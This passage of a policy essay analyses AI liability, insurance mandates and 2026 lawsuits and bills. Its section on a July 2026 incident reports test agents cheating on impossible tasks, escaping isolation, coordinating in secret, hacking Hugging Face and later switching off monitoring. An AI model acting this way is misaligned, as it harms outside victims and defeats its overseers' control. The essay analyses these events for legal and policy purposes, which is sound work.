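The premiums are calculated on the assumption that investors supply the money the premiums don't provide and require an extra 8% a year for risking it. The higher premium is 8.3% of the insured sum, which happens to fall within the 6% to 10% that insurers told Trout they would charge for AI catastrophe cover.

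An insurer could ignore the shared fault, charge $10,700 and hold $20 million. It would make money in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year it could pay victims only two cents for every dollar it owed. It would then be judgment-proof itself, so compulsory insurance works only if regulators also check that insurers can pay.

The insurer also learns less about the risk when its customers fail together. If they failed independently, the insurer could soon tell from ten claims a year whether the annual risk was 1% or 5%. But if they all fail together, the chance of ten years without a claim is 90% when the annual risk is 1% and still 60% when it is 5%, so 10,000 policy-years of records without a claim would barely help the insurer tell which risk it faced.

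Reinsurance helps an insurer only if the reinsurer's other customers do not suffer losses at the same time, which is unlikely if firms everywhere rely on a few models. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out that firms also share software libraries, data sets and cloud services. A change in copyright or privacy law could also make many firms liable at once for things they did years earlier.

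Insurers can survive a failure that hits many customers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Trout cites early reports that premiums barely rose. Low coverage limits and exclusions for catastrophes help cyber insurers survive such events, but they leave more of the loss with customers and victims.

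An insurer that spreads its policies across five different models could still face claims from customers on all of them if those customers' agents reacted badly to one another. In the Flash Crash, programs from many firms fell into the same spiral, although those firms had written their own software.

However, a single insurer that covers all the interacting firms has a better incentive to prevent harm than any one of them. An insurer that covered all three deployers in the earlier example would save the full 400 from each precaution and could make the precautions a condition of cover. If each firm had a different insurer, the insurers would have the same problem as the firms.

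### What happened with cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then give discounts to firms that adopted them. The market grew to nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, by Munich Re's estimate. But *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance did little to make computer systems safer.

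Reportedly, insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire instead of a technical inspection. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its security saves nothing on premiums. Insurers may also avoid recording incidents in detail, for fear that plaintiffs will obtain the records. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry and led to large increases in premiums.

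The two deployers introduced at the start show why this kind of pricing matters. Deployer A could spend 20,000 to prevent 40,000 of expected harm, but an insurer that can't tell A from B charges both the average, 32,500. If the policy covers the whole loss, A gains nothing by taking the precaution and skips it. The insurer stays solvent and the victims get paid, but expected harm is no lower than with no liability, and the total cost is the same 65,000.

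*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, interprets the same history differently, crediting the questionnaires with raising security standards across many businesses. It also describes lower premiums for firms with good safeguards. Neither side compares insured firms with similar uninsured ones, whereas Boomhower could compare oil companies that had to post bonds in different months. Schwarcz and Wolff have good evidence that insurers priced security crudely, but much less evidence that insurance had no effect on security.

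They expect AI to be harder still because few companies report failures they can hide, the technology changes before insurers can collect much data, and even developers disagree about how to make models safe. They conclude that only ex ante regulation is likely to change developers' behaviour much, and want governments to start by requiring incident reports, audits and tests.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the total risk quite well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the largest claims, including one of about $1.4 billion by the drug company Merck, were made under property policies. Trout blames the pandemic for the later surge in cyber claims, but the surge began in 2019, before the pandemic.

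Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones. But even a crude premium rises as a company deploys more systems in riskier industries, so it discourages excessive activity. This would correct one fault of negligence law, though it would not change A's decision to skip the precaution.

### When insurers reduce harm

In Trout's account, insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for major accidents seems to have made them more careful. Specialist insurers and mutuals are also better at preventing losses, because they understand the industry and keep more of the benefit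 of preventing accidents.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by helping customers avoid blame. For example, lawyers can keep damaging information out of court. Strict liability makes this less worthwhile, since a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, a monopoly insurer might even oppose safety research, because a better precaution could raise the standard courts expect of all its customers.

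Trout's other case studies suggest that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even when they are very unsure how likely it is. Life insurers had used epidemic models for years and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers stopped offering this cover or raised its price steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

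Trout points out that governments and markets did not foresee these events either. That is a fair defence of insurers, but it weakens the case for relying on them to predict what regulators can't. If nobody has imagined a harm, insurers charge nothing for it until it happens, and afterwards they may refuse to cover it just when victims most need the protection.

Governments can make insurers think about such events earlier. The federal terrorism insurance programme requires insurers to estimate every year what they would lose in hypothetical attacks, and an article in AI Frontiers proposes adapting the exercise to AI. Insurers could estimate their losses if a widely used model failed or a market full of agents stopped trading, though someone would still have to think of the scenarios.

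### Which firms should have to insure

Trout uses the term "narrow, deep and restrictive mandate" for the plan to have a few leading developers carry very large policies. The alternative, a broad, shallow mandate, would have many developers and deployers carry smaller policies that can exclude catastrophes. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business and underprice their policies to win customers. The largest AI companies would use captives, insurers they own, which have little reason to restrain them.

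Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose so much on one customer that it would have to study the causes of a disaster before any claims came in. The law would accept only insurers with high financial strength ratings, which makes it more likely that they could pay.

The Texas bond rule seems to have worked even though it was about as broad and shallow as a mandate can be, which is some evidence against this view. But the rule enforced a familiar duty. A broad mandate may work for AI where the precautions are equally familiar, such as limits on what an agent can spend. For rare disasters, Trout's version seems better.

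Neither version suits harm from interacting agents very well. The narrow one leaves out deployers, whose choices affect how agents interact. The broad one covers deployers, but probably through many competing insurers that each see only part of the problem. Trout's mandate also requires lawmakers to name the catastrophes that policies must cover, so they would need to know what kinds of disaster to list, though they wouldn't need to estimate probabilities.

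### Allen's four proposals

Allen wants the government to help insurers find out what they are insuring. The Geneva Association judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. It failed one because insurers know far less than their customers about how those customers use AI, and another because of the size of the largest possible loss. The CSIS paper describes the third test as the frequency of losses in one place and as their average size in another.

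The first proposal is a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting. This is the most useful of the four proposals. It would help insurers price common failures long before it helped them price rare ones that affect every customer at once.

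Allen also asks state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, and to set a date by which insurers must declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks, starting in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least find out before an accident.

Allen suggests a layered federal backstop, like the American nuclear scheme, for losses too large for private insurers. One version would start with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars and then public money. Congress would prepare the scheme now but wait for better data before starting it. A backstop would compensate victims, but it could weaken companies' incentive to prevent the largest disasters unless they paid for the protection according to their risk.

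The last proposal is to license independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 for a voluntary trial with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but verifiers would still want repeat business from the developers they check.

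Verification could also replace liability instead of supporting it. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would presume that a verified company was not liable for harm in the category the verifier had approved. The victim could overcome this only with strong evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk. If an honest company and an honest verifier both missed a danger, the victim would probably get nothing. The outcome would then depend on a forecast, much as it does under a licence.

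### Paying twice to insure the same injury

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability might cost more than it saved, even if insurers could price AI well. Many victims already have health insurance. If the company that injured them must pay as well, its customers fund its liability insurance through higher prices and so pay for two kinds of insurance against the same injury.

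Suppose a product causes expected injury losses of 100 per customer under negligence and 90 under strict liability. If legal and administrative costs equal the damages, as in the estimates Shavell cites, the liability system costs 90 to run and prevents only 10 in losses. The victim's health insurer may be able to get reimbursed by the company. That avoids paying the victim twice, but not the cost of running a liability system alongside health insurance.

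This objection is serious for products that mostly injure their buyers. It is weaker when an AI agent harms strangers, who benefit from greater safety without paying the higher price. Health insurance also doesn't cover money that an agent loses or steals. Whether strict liability is worth its cost also depends on how much harm it prevents. In the example, it would be worthwhile if it cut expected injuries from 100 to 40, because it would prevent 60 of harm for 40 in costs.

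## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and California's lawsuit

An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, was the best known of the incidents that led cyber insurers to review their policies in August 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents carried it out together while the company was testing how well they could hack. They worked together, so this was an interaction harm, but a single rich company had built and run them all. A court could therefore apply strict liability much more easily than after a crash caused by many firms' programs. California has nevertheless sued mainly to change what OpenAI does in future.

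### How the agents worked together

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises that each was meant to do alone. Mistakes in the test made some exercises impossible, and many of the agents assigned to those began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

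The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. METR concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

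The attack also resulted from a misunderstanding. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they expected the scoring system to check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign that they tampered with public models. The company has since said that they got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the company logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and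 13 July.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own tests, according to KQED. OpenAI's technical report, which Fortune (2026) summarised in August, confirms that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

METR has much better evidence of how the agents cooperated than of what OpenAI should have expected. It looked mostly at the week of the attack and did not examine earlier escapes. The transcripts were so long that METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

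### What California alleges

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. Bonta makes two claims in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a community shares. The Illinois court that closed the Wilsonville waste site also relied on nuisance law. The other is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising to test its models securely and under close watch.

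Neither claim is for negligence, but much of the argument would fit a negligence claim. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges that the company removes safeguards from experimental models that it builds into public ones, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI's account supports part of this. Its staff had discovered an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but agents escaped again two days later and nobody noticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

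Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says it had told the public about only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, because opening an off-limits file and breaking into another company might each count as one incident. Any incidents after July also can't show that the July attack was foreseeable.

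A more specific allegation is that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). In a negligence case, this could matter more than the 80 incidents, because a court could compare OpenAI's conduct with that policy instead of deciding for itself what precautions were right. Other developers might respond by committing to less in their own policies.

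OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point that the problem is common. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from tests to cheat, according to The Decoder.

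But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that tug owners should have equipped their tugs with working radios, even though most owners did not. Pusateri's reply would be irrelevant under strict liability. It is a stronger argument against a court order, which would bind OpenAI but leave its competitors free to run the same tests.

### A lawsuit about future conduct

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance (abatement) and stop the alleged unlawful practices (an injunction). He is also asking for civil penalties, restitution of any money the company improperly obtained, and any profits it made from the violations, but not for damages.

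The penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs counted, it would be $88 million. The European Parliament's draft had a similar ambiguity because it capped damages per "operation" without defining the term. The penalties would not depend on how much Hugging Face lost, so they would not make OpenAI weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. The profits would also be hard to calculate, because a test earns nothing directly.

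The orders would therefore matter most. A judge could tell OpenAI to obey the law, which would add little, or could list the safeguards it must use. A detailed list would amount to ex ante regulation of one company by the judge. The judge could learn from a well-documented failure, but would still have to predict which safeguards will work on the next models.

Writing a court order that stays effective may be difficult. After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If a judge had ordered more monitoring in August, the judge might have had to rewrite the order in October.

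Bonta gives one good reason for wanting more than damages, which is that people who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. Suppose 10,000 businesses each spent $5,000 on extra security because of the July attack, for a total of $50 million. An ordinary claim for damages would probably fail because no agent had attacked them, so a company that paid only its victims would ignore that cost.

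### Who else has sued

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it had taken no action by late September. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face works with AI developers every day and seems to have lost little, so it may see no point in suing one of the largest.

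LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against hacking. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST relies on a state law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

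That law removes one defense but does not make OpenAI strictly liable. The hacking law that LASST cites covers anyone who "knowingly" enters a computer system, or causes someone else's system to be entered, without permission. LASST may struggle to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly if the company was unaware of the attack. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. It seeks court orders, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

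Many other possible victims are even less likely to sue. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. Bonta alleges they also made about 17,000 edits to another wiki and uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software. Each of these losses is probably too small to justify a lawsuit, though together they may be substantial.

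Other plaintiffs have also concentrated on future conduct. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX to halt the development of advanced AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). That suit at least does not single out OpenAI, but a court would have to predict a great deal to grant the nonprofits' request.

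*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated the lawsuit's allegations in a newsletter on 22 November. Press coverage since then has not described a court ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI, but defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### What strict liability would have changed

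If OpenAI had been strictly liable and Hugging Face had sued, Hugging Face would have had to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and how much this cost. OpenAI has admitted the break-in, so the parties would have had little to dispute except the amount. OpenAI's liability would not have depended on what it knew in June, how closely it watched its tests or whether it followed its own policy.

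This would have saved a lot of legal work, but it might not have changed who won. OpenAI resumed testing just after its staff had dealt with one escape, so a jury could easily have found the company negligent.

OpenAI could also have paid the damages, and it would have had nobody to share them with, because it built the agents, launched them and could have stopped them all. The deployer's calculation still applies to a firm that owns the whole fleet, however complicated the agents' cooperation was. Other parties played small parts at most. The test's designers had accidentally included impossible exercises, and OpenAI might have argued that Hugging Face should have protected itself better.

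It is less certain that strict liability would have prevented the attack. Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $2 million in staff time and repairs, and that when OpenAI resumed testing, it could have estimated a 25% chance of a similar break-in. Its expected damages would then have been $500,000. If waiting for a safer test environment would have cost $10 million in delayed research, OpenAI would have gone ahead even under strict liability.

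Waiting would become worthwhile if the same tests also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that did $20 billion of harm, perhaps by shutting down hospitals, because that would add $20 million of expected harm. A strictly liable company that could pay $20 billion would have reason to count this risk, but could do so only if somebody there had thought of it and estimated it sensibly. If nobody had, paying Hugging Face $2 million would not reveal the mistake.

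### If seven firms had owned the agents

Suppose the 700 attacking agents had belonged to seven firms, 100 to each, and had met on the open internet. All seven firms would be strictly liable.

| | OpenAI owned every agent | Seven firms owned 100 agents each |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Hugging Face could sue | One company that admits the agents were its own | Seven companies, once somebody had identified them |
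| What a firm saves by preventing $700,000 of harm | $700,000 | $100,000, if the firms share the loss equally |
| Who could have stopped every agent | OpenAI | No single firm |
| Who has the agents' records | OpenAI | Seven companies, each with a reason to blame the others |
| How many of 80 earlier escapes a firm would know about | 80 | 11 or 12, if it knew only about its own |

Hugging Face still would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and California's ban on blaming the AI would apply to all seven firms. But Hugging Face would have to prove that each firm caused the harm, which would be as hard as after the Flash Crash. Under the usual test, each firm caused all of the harm if the attack needed more than 600 agents, and no firm caused any of it if 600 were enough.

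A single owner can at least investigate this. OpenAI could rerun the same agents in a sealed copy of the environment, with fewer each time, which nobody could do with the trading programs of the Flash Crash. The results might vary between runs, but they would be better than guesswork. Seven firms could do the same only by sharing their unreleased models with one another, which competitors facing a lawsuit would be reluctant to do.

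Hugging Face might prefer to blame the firm whose agent handed out so much of the work. That firm could reply that another agent would have taken over, since METR found that the busiest coordinator was the chosen successor of the agent that had set up the main channel. About 500 agents used the channel without joining the attack, and some may have passed on information the attackers needed. A court would have to decide whether those agents' owners were also liable.

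The attack would also have been harder to predict, because a firm that tested only its own hundred agents might have seen nothing alarming. Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable would be weaker against a firm that knew about 11 escapes instead of 80. The firms could have warned one another, but they would have learned much less if each had published only a third of its incidents, as Bonta says OpenAI did.

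### Whether the threat of liability made OpenAI look ahead

OpenAI already faced some liability in July 2026, since a victim could sue it for negligence and it could no longer blame its agents' autonomy. Bonta points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Yet according to LASST's complaint, it took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, without finding out that agents could still escape. OpenAI was much better placed than any regulator to foresee the harm, but the prospect of paying for it did not make the company look closely enough.

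The other reading is that OpenAI has never faced the kind of liability economists have in mind. It could expect to pay only if a victim sued and proved fault, and the main victim has apparently not sued. If OpenAI had assumed in July that such an attack would cost it very little in damages, it would have been right so far. On this view, the attack is evidence against weak liability but does not show whether strict liability would have worked.

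Few people would have predicted that 700 agents would break into another company because of a check that did not exist, and one of the outside investigators wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That helps OpenAI only if it needed to predict the details. OpenAI had already seen agents escape, and it could have delayed the tests or watched them more closely without knowing where the agents would go next or why. Its mistake in July seems to have been more about continuing after a warning than about failing to imagine the danger.

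Legal pressure may have had some effect since then. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, while Bonta was investigating the company. He served it with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But two months of bad publicity may also have contributed to the pause, and a pause of less than a week is a small change.

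The lawsuits may also make developers less willing to investigate themselves, as Ramakrishnan feared. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand transcripts and let it publish what it found. A month later, LASST quoted the findings in court. Bonta uses OpenAI's count of its own failures and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. METR acknowledges that its researchers worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of the report's wording.

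Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it is sharing information constructively. Fifteen states have joined a coalition demanding more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Strict liability would ease this conflict a little, because Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's internal records would still matter to a jury considering punitive damages and to a judge deciding what safeguards to order.

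## The American proposal of 2026 to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules

Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Trump administration made liability its main answer to dangerous AI. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's work on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

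The economists' argument for liability, which this resembles, depends on strict liability. Bessent and Sacks would keep the law as it is, which usually means negligence, so courts would still have to estimate the risk.

### Bessent's reasons

Bessent's main reason was that the companies control the risk. "They can slow down any time they want to," he told CNBC, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack. He also accused AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of "an extinction-level event" while asking the government to remove their liability. The figure seems to come from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had called the risk over the next decade low and put it at no more than 10%.

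Bessent is right that a company protected from lawsuits would have less reason to be careful. But extinction is an especially poor example, because nobody would be left to sue.

Companies are also less free to slow down than he suggests. Suppose a pause would save a company $1 billion in expected damages. Pausing alone would cost it $3 billion, mostly in customers lost to rivals, while a joint pause would cost it only $500 million. The company would agree to a joint pause but would not pause alone, even though most of the $3 billion would go to its rivals and so would not be a loss to society.

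President Trump relied less on lawsuits by victims. He said the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of control. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force's demands amounted to strict liability and a reporting rule, but it named no penalties, and its press statement gave victims no right to sue.

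### What the companies had asked for

Bessent said the companies wanted a "liability shield", but he is the only source for that request in Pringle's article. The public statements it describes contain different requests. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down and suggested that the US government would need to help coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted governments to put guardrails around the technology.

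Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, described a different exemption at a Senate hearing on 30 September, saying the companies wanted protection from antitrust law, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a joint pause might violate it. An exemption would let companies agree to slow down, but it would not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI for a break-in. Bessent may have been thinking of the same request, since an antitrust exemption would remove one kind of liability. Hawley's account is more specific, though it also comes from a critic.

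An earlier bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, did propose limiting AI developers' liability when licensed professionals use their products, according to PYMNTS. A patient harmed by a doctor's reliance on an AI tool might then have had a claim against the doctor but not the developer.

Refusing a liability shield preserves existing liability but adds none, so Bessent's policy works only if current law makes somebody pay for the harm. Legal experts see two large gaps in that law.

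### A hacking law that requires intent

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the department, says he would not rely on the CFAA as it stands for such a case.

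Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know this might happen. After several incidents, Kajunju says, another one is at least "knowing". This seems to stretch the word. A bus company knows that some of its drivers will crash this year, but that does not mean it knowingly causes each crash. Repeated incidents are better evidence of carelessness or recklessness, which the CFAA's main offences do not cover.

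The CFAA already lets some victims sue for damages, including those who have lost at least $5,000 in a year, but they must prove an offence under the Act, which raises the same problem of intent. Ordinary negligence law does not require intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that AI companies could be held accountable both under state tort law and through the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

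Negligence law still gives no compensation to people harmed by a company that took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, whose plan for punitive damages rests on strict liability, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Ohm said that if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession. The difference between an agent and an employee also matters in civil law, where an employer must usually pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it supervised them. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong that would make its owner liable in this way. A company that replaces employees with agents might therefore reduce its liability without reducing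 the risk of harm.

Ohm asked Congress to let people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected to such incidents. Hugging Face lost data and staff time, so it would have had to rely on the first proposal.

### Whether the developer or the deployer pays

The other gap concerns harm by an agent that one company built and another deployed. California no longer lets either company blame the agent's autonomy, but Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that state law does not settle how to divide responsibility between them. This uncertainty weakens both companies' incentives to prevent harm, because each can hope that a court will make the other pay.

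Yao would have courts study the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did, and look for the point where the agent left the task. The legal rule would depend on how the two were working together:

| How the user and agent worked | Legal rules Yao would apply |
|---|---|
| The user controlled each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings |
| The user set a goal and the agent chose the steps | The test for independent contractors, which asks who controlled the work |
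| The agent gave advice and the user acted on it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| The agent changed its aims without checking with the user | The rules for employees who go off on business of their own, and strict product liability |

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had clearly authorised the agent to contact people, but for Yao the crucial question is whether a large payment was part of the plan he shared with the agent or a step it chose without showing him.

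The log would be much better evidence than a jury's guess about what the agent was "trying" to do. Companies that expect to lose might keep poor logs, so Yao would make good record-keeping part of a developer's duty of care. That duty would also include building agents that check the limits of their task and confirm important steps with the user. A court would still have to decide how much checking was enough.

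Yao's method is less useful for harm that arises from interaction between agents, because such harm can occur even when every agent stays within its task. In the Flash Crash, the mutual fund company's program sold at 9% of trading volume, as the company had instructed, so a perfect log would have shown no departure from the plan.

### Two bills

Two proposals from October 2026 would fill parts of these gaps. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), in Chinese, gives the most detailed account of its provisions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October.

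| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers and operators (deployers and users) | Developers |
| For what harm | Damage and loss from hacking | Harm that AI agents do to other people |
| Standard for developers | Liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack | Liable even if they took reasonable care |
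| Standard for operators | Liable for reckless use | Existing law |
| Consequences | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Damages |
| Compulsory insurance | None reported | None reported |
| Harm by several firms' agents | No special rule reported | No special rule reported |

The bill's reported standard for developers is closer to negligence than to the "reckless" design Hawley speaks of. Developers of capable agents would find it hard to deny that they should have known their agents could hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a judge or jury would have to make the estimate that regulators find difficult. The standard for operators is less clear. As 葉 describes it, an operator must know that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage. This is an odd test because the law does not recognise an agent's state of mind.

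Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $2 million of damage, although its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the hospital could recover nothing from the developer, and could recover from the operator only if the operator had been reckless. Under Trahan's draft, the developer would owe the full $2 million. If the attacker used a downloadable model from a developer that American courts cannot reach, Trahan's draft would help little, but the Hawley–Murphy bill would still apply to a reckless operator in the United States.

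If agents from seven developers carried out the break-in together, Trahan's draft would have the usual weakness of shared strict liability, because a developer that prevented some of the harm might save only a seventh of the damages for it. The Hawley–Murphy bill would excuse careful developers, so it could give each one a stronger incentive to take care, provided that a careless developer had to pay for all the harm. The ordinary rules on dividing losses, which differ from state to state, would presumably apply.

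The Hawley–Murphy bill would not apply if the agents crashed a market without hacking anyone. Trahan's draft might apply, but only if its final wording counts purely financial losses as harm.

Without compulsory insurance, either bill could leave victims of a small firm unpaid. The criminal penalties in the Hawley–Murphy bill partly make up for this, because a manager can go to prison even if the company has no money. But the penalties will not deter a manager who fails to foresee the harm, and they do not compensate anyone.

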